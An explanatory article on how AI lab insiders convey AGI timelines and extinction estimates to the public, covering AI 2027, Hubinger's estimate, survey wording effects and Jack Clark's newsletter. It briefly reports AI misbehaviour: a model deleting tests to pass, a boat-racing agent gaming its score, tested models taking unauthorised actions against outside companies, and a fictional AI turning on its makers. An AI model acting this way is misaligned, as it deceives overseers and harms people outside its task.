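# How AI researchers tell the public about risk and timelines, and what changes when insiders become writers

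## Who speaks about AI risk, and through which channels

People who build advanced AI publish forecasts and warnings for general readers about how soon AI will match or overtake human ability, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe when it does. Some run AI companies, some work for them, and some have quit, occasionally in order to speak publicly. They write newsletters, essays, open letters and social media posts, and most of their readers cannot check what they report from inside the companies.

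### What a frontier lab is, and what its staff can see

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though which companies qualify is a matter of judgement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, applies the term only to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An insider is anyone who works at a frontier lab, and a former insider is one who has left.

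Insiders' main advantage is that they see the models before other people do. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and adjustments before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff widely used the company's Mythos model while it was still in development, and that Anthropic put their average productivity gain from a preview version at four times. Someone who has worked with such a system for months bases forecasts on evidence that readers have not seen.

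The public hears about a model's abilities when the company releases it or shortly afterwards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that it is unclear from outside whether companies examine the models they keep for themselves in the same way. This gap in public knowledge may widen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected that models able to do AI research would be kept for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company that uses its best systems to speed up its own research also sets the pace of its later releases, so these private models matter outside the company too.

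Insiders also know what happened in testing. Charnock and colleagues listed information about internal models that developers should disclose but that no standard procedure yet covers. The list includes how long a model runs before a human steers it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Governments are not much better informed than the public about such matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and watch for new risks.

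Labs also keep their research plans private. A lab has commercial reasons not to disclose the date of its next big training run, or how it splits its computing power between customers and its own researchers, and both affect how fast AI will improve.

Even insiders have limited knowledge. A researcher at OpenAI sees little of what Anthropic is doing, and this month's test results are little help in predicting where AI will be in three years.

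### The vocabulary

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He had dropped that estimate by May 2023, DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

The level of ability in question is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One such system could keep a company's books, translate a novel and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a competent person in that trade. Exact definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues require human performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated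 adult, which they score from 0 to 100 per cent using the kinds of test that psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general. Two forecasters who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be predicting different events.

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, defines it similarly, as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and military planners at their own work would be a good candidate. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because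 it can only play chess.

Many insiders expect superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. The point at which this cycle sustains itself without people is called an "intelligence explosion". In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its coding AI was doing. Its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, added that AI could not yet design and train its own successors unaided. They warned that it might soon do so, and Scientific American covered the doubts about this warning in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

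Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. If an engineer asks a model to make a program pass its tests and the model deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. Researchers worry about the same mismatch in systems that are far more capable and much less supervised.

An extinction estimate, or p(doom) in the field's slang, is a person's stated probability that AI will kill all or nearly all people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his above 10 per cent for the next decade, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Nolan compared this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because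 Hubinger's has a ten-year deadline and concerns the death of everyone, while the survey question also included disasters that leave people alive.

### Four kinds of speaker

Executives see the most of their companies' work and have the most to gain or lose from what they say about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind decide what their companies build, and any forecast from one of them is also a message to investors, customers and regulators, whether or not he intends it. Nolan noted that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while their people were warning about the product.

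Current employees are closer to the experiments, but they answer to an employer. Those who write under their own names often add that they do so in a personal capacity. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, opened with that disclaimer before writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Others stay anonymous. Thirteen people signed the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Of the five who still worked at a lab, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed as "Anonymous".

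Former staff can usually speak more freely, but their inside knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that he resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

Some researchers who speak about AI risk never worked at a lab. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley come up repeatedly. They have no lab career to protect, but they also can't see unreleased models. Both have warned about AI for years and endorsed the 2024 letter, but they are not typical of academics. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current lab researchers, four former ones and nine academics, among others, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

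The interviewees disagreed about why. A former lab researcher said people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Some people at the labs conceded that those who join tend to be "deep believers". More sceptical interviewees said a lab that depends on investors has a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". Of the 182 people invited, 25 volunteered, so the study is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people hold each view.

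People also change groups. Anca Dragan signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from May 2023, as a Berkeley professor. By July 2026 Dragan was head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and signed that summer's staff letter in that role, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

### The channels

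Longer formats give writers room to explain their reasoning. A newsletter appears on a schedule, so regular readers can see the writer's views change. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes the weekly newsletter Import AI. A long essay can present a whole argument, from premises to policy. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, went viral, and Aschenbrenner then founded a hedge fund of the same name to bet on AI. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #78*, a newsletter issue on the events of July 2026, the fund had sold most of its stocks after significant losses. A scenario is a dated story of one possible future. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the scenario people in the field cite most readily, and its dates let readers compare the forecast with what actually happens.

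An open letter sacrifices detail to attract many signatories. Each of them has to accept every word, which keeps the text short and tends to make it vague. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said it published its one-sentence statement in 2023 because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list would show each of them how many others shared that concern. Such a list is good evidence that a worry is widespread among a certain kind of person, but it doesn't show how worried any of them is, or why.

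Researchers can post on social media without an editor, but when they give an interview, a journalist chooses what to publish. Hinton used both channels on the same day in May 2023, and each carried only part of his position. He spoke to the New York Times about the dangers of AI, and on Twitter he denied that he had left Google in order to criticise it, writing that "Google has acted very responsibly".

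A resignation statement explains why the writer left, and part of its force comes from the job the writer gave up. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 is a recent example. Statements also move between channels. Saunders attached the 2024 open letter to his Senate testimony as an appendix, which put a text by thirteen people, six of them anonymous, into the legislative record.

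### From May 2023 to the summer of 2026

Warnings about AI were already common in the spring of 2023, and in March several technology leaders had signed a letter asking developers to pause for six months. Insiders' concerns drew particular attention, according to the Associated Press's *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023). Hinton, then 75, left Google at the start of May, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without weighing the effect on the company. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Later statements went beyond expressing concern.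 In their 2024 letter, the employees demanded protection for critics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed it, the Center for AI Safety reported.

In 2026 the warnings came from more senior people. In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated means of pausing AI development, and in July the public learned that models under test had taken unauthorised actions against outside companies. That changed the discussion, and Altman, until then a leading proponent of acceleration, said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that co-founders and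 chief scientists were taking up a cause that had once belonged to sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Meta's chief scientist signed the July staff letter, although Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was arguing for optimism in the Wall Street Journal at about the same time. By September the sponsors of state AI safety laws were calling the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published.

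By then, a member of the public could hear that AI might end humanity from the head of a company that sells it, an engineer who worked there, another who had just quit, and a professor who had never worked there. These people know different things and face different consequences for being wrong. What readers can learn from their statements depends on who makes them and through which channel.

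## How a private estimate becomes a public forecast

Forecasters who think hard about AGI usually spread probability over many dates rather than settle on one. Before the public sees the forecast, someone picks one figure to represent the spread, puts it into a sentence, and shortens the sentence to a headline. Each step loses information, even when everyone involved is honest.

### One forecaster, two dates

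A hypothetical researcher gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of the next three years. The remaining 43 per cent covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
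| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The mode is the single most likely date. Here it is 2027, provided no later year has more than a 20 per cent chance. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is 2030, the year in which the running total of the probabilities passes 50 per cent.

The researcher will say 2027 to a journalist who asks for the most likely year, and 2030 to one who asks when AGI becomes more likely than not. Both answers truthfully describe the same forecast, but if the interviews appear a year apart, readers will think it has slipped by three years.

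The researcher can't give a mean, because nobody can average 2027 with "never". The researcher could average only the futures in which AGI arrives, but that answers a different question, and the result depends heavily on the distant years. If 10 of the 43 points stand for "never" and the other 33 for dates that average 2045, the mean arrival year is 2034.

Readers who are told only "2027" also won't know that the researcher is 80 per cent confident AGI will not arrive that year. Giving only "2030" omits the one-in-five chance that it comes in 2027, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for AGI.

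Real forecasts have much the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes a probability curve by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the lead author of *AI 2027*, for when AI might equal or outdo the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance that it happens by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 per cent of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five years", and that "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary, though it understates what the curve contains.

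Ord also divides the curve by US presidential term, which gives 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for later. This breakdown fits in a sentence and preserves far more of the forecast than any single year does.

### Putting a probability into words

Many published forecasts give no probability. Ord quotes two statements by Dario Amodei. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he put it as "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". A reader could take "most likely" to mean a chance above 50 per cent, or only that no other period is likelier, as with 2027 in the invented example, which is the most likely year at 20 per cent. "Possibly" is a weaker claim still, and in the February statement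 Amodei expressed near-certainty only about the 2030 date.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds the probability behind Anthropic's official prediction similarly unclear. Some statements by the company and Amodei, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50 per cent, but others do not. Without a stated probability, nobody can say how wrong the company would be if the date passed without AGI.

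The word "could" causes similar trouble. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" as a common mistake. Someone can truthfully say "AI could transform the economy by 2028" whether they think the chance is 3 per cent or 90 per cent.

Ord suspects that much of the public argument about timelines arises because people describe different parts of similar probability curves. Those who worry about catastrophe stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter most. More cautious commentators say that 10 to 20 years is likelier. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years.

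### *AI 2027*: a mode in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence within about a year. China steals one of its models, staff find signs that a later one is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, while in the other the company slows down and people stay in control.

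Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, described how he and others wrote the forecast in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

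*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to its foreword. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the result away and started again. Lifland said they added the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might make them look more certain than they were.

A story leaves out more of the range of possible outcomes than a single date does, because the writer has to choose one event at every turn. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of them. Some details that the team did include were also unlikely. It gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per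 cent chance to the particular goals that the fictional AI develops.

The year in the title, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the team kept 2027 because shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median was 2031. The project's published history gives medians for only these two authors, though Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

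Readers had some warning of this. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario calls its account of 2027 "roughly our median guess", which is easy to misread because the phrase refers to how quickly AI improves during that year, not to when the year's events will happen. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword stating plainly that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

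Lifland said the title helped make readers focus on dates more than the team expected. Many came away thinking that AGI could arrive soon, as the team intended, but some fixed on 2027 exactly. The scenario also drew far more attention than the team had predicted. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, people will treat the team's view as discredited, because so many outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

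### The revisions, and how newspapers reported them

The authors have revised their forecasts several times since. The table gives their medians for AGI, which they define as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
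|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Outside critics found faults in the forecasting model behind the scenario, and Lifland's change in July 2025 followed corrections to it. On 31 December the team released a replacement model, which put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

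The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both medians moved mainly because AI agents were improving at coding faster than either forecaster had expected.

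The August revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI doubles their speed today, that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a ten-month doubling time, the same formula gives early 2030. The full model is more elaborate, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also drew on revenue trends and their scoring of *AI 2027*'s predictions.

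The same post also redefined the forecasts. The dates are now given on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Until then, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for such delays, and some had assumed there would be none. Differences between dates given before and after August may therefore reflect the new definition as well as changed views.

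Kokotajlo's older record has the same weakness. The project puts the median at 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. But the first two are rough inferences from the probability Kokotajlo gave for human-level AI by 2040, and the third is a forecast of when humanity would pass a "point of no return". The November 2023 entry is about the automation of remote jobs. Kokotajlo clearly came to expect AGI much sooner, but a line through these points connects answers to several different questions.

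News outlets made larger errors. In January 2026 AI Futures Project listed mistakes in reports by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, among others. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The forecasters had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and in their story the extinction comes three years later. Several outlets also tried to show how far Kokotajlo had changed his mind by comparing his earlier most likely year with a date from the new model. That date was a different statistic and came from Lifland's settings, which the project's website showed by default, but the outlets attributed it to Kokotajlo. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

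The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. One of them said in a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had written to each publication and that only one had replied, denying that anything was wrong.

Good reporting can be out of date too. AXRP published its interview with Lifland on 3 August 2026 but evidently recorded it months earlier, because Lifland describes the project's next scenario, which came out on 9 July, as unfinished. The medians in the interview are close to January's, so listeners in August heard forecasts that the authors had replaced in April.

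### How the question changes the answer

Even a researcher's original probability distribution depends on how someone asks for it. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 and 2023 surveys of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, whose results are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

The surveys used two similar-sounding milestones. AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

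In 2022, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 and of full automation of labor by 2164. In 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116. The gap had shrunk from 104 years to 69, but a reporter could still have used the 2023 survey to write either that experts expected machines to outdo people by mid-century or that they didn't expect it until the next century. Neither definition requires anyone to adopt the machines, so slow adoption doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps respondents pictured a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation", and something smaller and easier to automate when they read "task".

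AI Impacts (2022) also varied the form of the question. It asked some people how likely full automation was within 10, 20 or 50 years. It gave others a probability and asked them to name the year by which full automation would be that likely. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way, but the surveyors could not assume that respondents were consistent.

Wording also affected the extinction estimates. Nolan noted that the 2022 survey's median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe outcome rose from 5 per cent to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

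The 2023 survey worded its risk question four ways, and the median answer was at least 5 per cent each time. AI Impacts called the answers consistent in a post that DailyAI reproduced. But the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording. Most headlines left out these shares. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance AI could wipe out humanity. That claim presents the median of widely differing estimates as a shared belief, and it omits outcomes that are as bad as extinction but leave people alive.

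The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, appears to be the latest in the series. In a newer poll, about 60 people at an AI safety summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 per cent and their mean 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. People at such a summit are more likely than most researchers to think the danger is large, so the poll does not show that the field has become more worried since 2023.

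### Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent"

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied on X to a colleague's resignation post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced the reply, in which Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and then "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger presents the belief that extinction is possible as shared, but the number as a personal estimate. The number is also a minimum, so Hubinger's own figure could be 11 or 40 per cent.

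The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gave three versions of the estimate on one page. The article, from the news agency AFP, correctly reported that Hubinger "estimated that risk at more than 10 percent over the next decade". A "Key Facts" box above it had Hubinger saying that "Anthropic estimates the risk", with the same figure and period. A summary higher up weakened the estimate to a risk that "could exceed 10 percent". The most serious error is in the box, which presents one employee's judgement as the company's finding at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Many people read such a box instead of the article.

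The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Hubinger accurately in its body, but its description reads "over 10% this decade". Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030 at the latest. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent would be about 1 per cent a year over Hubinger's decade, but about 2.4 per cent a year over the time left before the end of 2030. The error may come from Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and gave no probability.

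Other outlets kept the number and the period but altered the claim in smaller ways. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put its headline in quotation marks, although Hubinger had not written that exact phrase. A 10 per cent chance that AI "could" kill everyone is also, strictly, a weaker claim than a 10 per cent chance that it will. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dropped "I personally think", which makes the probability sound like a measured property of the technology. Nolan replaced ">" with "greater than" inside the quotation, which did not change the meaning.

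Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) left out Hubinger's figure and said that "AI researchers" had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. One chance in a billion is also non-zero, so the phrase omits what made Hubinger's post news. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* quotes the post in full, but its title exaggerates by presenting an employee's fear as a threat by the company.

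Hubinger had also said that the risk from current models was low. The Korea Times included that near the middle of its article, and none of the headlines mentioned it.

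## Import AI: how an insider's newsletter works

Most people learned of Hubinger's estimate through someone else's account of it, but a newsletter's readers get the writer's full text, including the caveats. Jack Clark has published Import AI, a weekly digest of AI research, since 2016, and he has worked for OpenAI or Anthropic for almost all of that time.

### From Bloomberg to Anthropic

Clark was a journalist before he worked at AI labs, and he kept the newsletter going after he joined them. He studied English literature and creative writing, covered data centres for The Register, a British technology site, and moved to Bloomberg in 2014. He spent two years there printing out AI papers at his employer's expense and plotting their results on charts, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile in Chinese. Progress in vision, speech and video games seemed to follow similar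 exponential curves, and he concluded that he was watching the early stages of one general technology.

In 2015 Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, who was helping to set up OpenAI. He then switched off the recorder and asked how he could get a job there. He later said he knew at that moment that he could no longer be a neutral reporter. His editor, Alistair Barr, advised him to stay at Bloomberg, because in the summer of 2016 OpenAI was less than a year old and depended on money from backers such as Elon Musk. Clark had left by 2 August.

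At OpenAI he worked on strategy and communications and became policy director. He took part in the 2019 decision to release the language model GPT-2 in stages, for fear of misuse. His author biography from those years, published by the technical publisher O'Reilly, lists both the job and the newsletter. In December 2020 he left with Dario Amodei and five others to found Anthropic because he had decided he would spend half his time arguing if he stayed. He led Anthropic's policy work, and by September 2026 he was its head of public benefit, as Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) reported in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

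Clark writes in *About*, the biography page of his website, that the century's greatest challenge is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. It is unclear how many people he reaches. An old description of the newsletter, which Big Kid Lab's *Newsletters* reproduces without a date, gives its audience as "more than ten thousand experts". It calls Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, so he wrote it in 2021 or later. In February 2026 his biography gave 70,000 readers a week. In April 2026 Frontier Voices, an online archive of writing by lab insiders, put the number of subscribers above 114,000. The difference between the two 2026 figures may not reflect growth, because the biography may have been out of date and not all subscribers read what they receive.

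### One issue, taken apart

Clark's *Import AI 482*, from November 2026, is a typical issue. It covers three pieces of research and one company launch, and ends with a short story. Each item has a headline in his own words, a joking subtitle, a description of who did the work, long quotations from them, a passage headed "Why this matters", and a link to the original. The layout lets a reader roughly separate the researchers' claims from Clark's.

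The first item is about AscendGYM, a test from a research institute in Shenzhen. It measures how well AI models can speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. The test uses Huawei chips, which Chinese developers rely on because US export controls keep the best Western ones from them. Clark reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In the passage he quotes, the researchers ask only whether an AI agent can make a working kernel faster within a budget. Clark's commentary is about geopolitics. He calls such software "an essential ingredient" for making China's computing more efficient, and presents it as a step towards Chinese recursive self-improvement. He may be right, but his summary doesn't show anyone using AscendGYM to build a better model.

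The second comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. An AI agent has to work out a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to the results. It designs four more experiments itself and must give a range for each property that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. The researchers sometimes alter the simulator without telling the agent, for example by leaving out heat that escapes through the sides. When the simulator was missing some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable ranges at their default settings. Clark takes this as a sign that the strongest models are learning to cope with broken equipment in general. The result is interesting evidence for that, but the test covers only one standard laboratory problem.

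The third item covers a company announcement instead of a paper. Two Stanford professors had raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up that aims to replace a few giant models with many small specialised ones. Clark admits the announcement has little technical detail and uses it to ask who will control the most capable AI. The fourth covers researchers in China who released 105,263 samples of sensor data to help drones recognise other drones. Clark suspects that armies will find the data nearly irrelevant compared with whatever data the fighting in Ukraine is producing, though he says he is "speculating wildly".

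The closing story is a memoir from 2033. Under a treaty called the Sentience Accords, machines may use their own inventions only after people can explain them. People therefore walk through enormous buildings designed to teach them the new science, and the narrator comes to suspect that the buildings are also training them to think like machines. Fiction can help readers feel what it is like for discovery to outrun understanding, which a table of benchmark scores cannot. It can also introduce a premise without arguing for it. Clark lists what inspired each story, and this list starts with "The singularity which has already begun", as if that were settled. The Accords also appear in issues 472, 473 and 476, so regular readers become quite familiar with one imagined future.

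### What Clark chooses to cover

Clark co-founded Anthropic but rarely writes about the company's work in his newsletter. Issues 472 to 482, published between September and November 2026, contain 49 items, not counting fiction, event notices and issue 477, which is a speech. None is about Anthropic's own research, while five are about Google's work and two are about OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic still appears in 15 of them, usually because someone has tested its models. A Claude model scores highest among AI systems in five of those tests, and GPT-6 Astra does in two. In *Import AI 480*, Clark leads with a start-up whose system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark includes that fact in a quotation but doesn't mention that he co-founded Anthropic.

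He sometimes covers Anthropic's research. In issue 454 he wrote about its experiment in having AI agents do alignment research, and he returned to it in issue 455.

The choice of subjects probably matters more than the choice of companies. At least eight of the 49 items concern AI that helps to build AI, which Clark considers the most important development. In *The Mind at the Frontier*, the blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026) went through issues 403 to 452 and found cybersecurity in 24 of the 50 and Chinese AI in 15. Clark can report every paper accurately and still leave readers thinking that self-improvement, hacking and competition with China make up a larger share of AI research than they do.

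### From reporting papers to "appropriate fear"

Clark built his early reputation by reading other people's papers. His own forecasts became more prominent around the beginning of 2025, when The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an issue in which he rejected claims that AI progress was slowing. He expected progress to speed up that year, partly because new models could use extra computing power to reason before they answered.

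In March 2025 Clark announced that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI", especially about its speed. The developer Simon Willison quoted the promise in a blog post (Willison, 2025, *Politico*), along with a forecast Clark had given to *Politico*. Clark expected systems with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in late 2026 or early 2027, which was also Anthropic's official prediction. By making the promise for both himself and Anthropic, Clark blurred the line between the newsletter he writes under his own name and his employer's communications.

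Later that month, though, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Clark was relatively pessimistic about how much AI would add to economic growth. In *Import AI 410*, from the same year, he wrote about people who go into AI policy because they literally believe AI could end the world, and about how hard that makes their work.

The essay that drew the most attention, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) published it in *Import AI 431* on 13 October. It opens with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argues that when people turn on the light to look at AI, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

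In this essay, Clark uses "optimist" in an unusual sense, to mean someone who thinks AGI can be built and may come soon. He says he came to this view reluctantly, after ten years of watching new abilities appear whenever researchers used more computing power. He is also hopeful about alignment, but says success isn't certain.

Clark gives two main reasons for fear. One is that AI systems may pursue the wrong goal. His example is an AI that he and Amodei described in 2016, which OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing video game for points. It never finished the race, because it had learned to circle in the middle of the course, endlessly hitting the same high-scoring barrel and setting the boat on fire. Clark thinks a chatbot trained to seem helpful has the same problem in a subtler form. His other reason is that AI had started to improve "bits of the next AI" with growing independence,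 though he wrote that it was not yet "self-improving AI".

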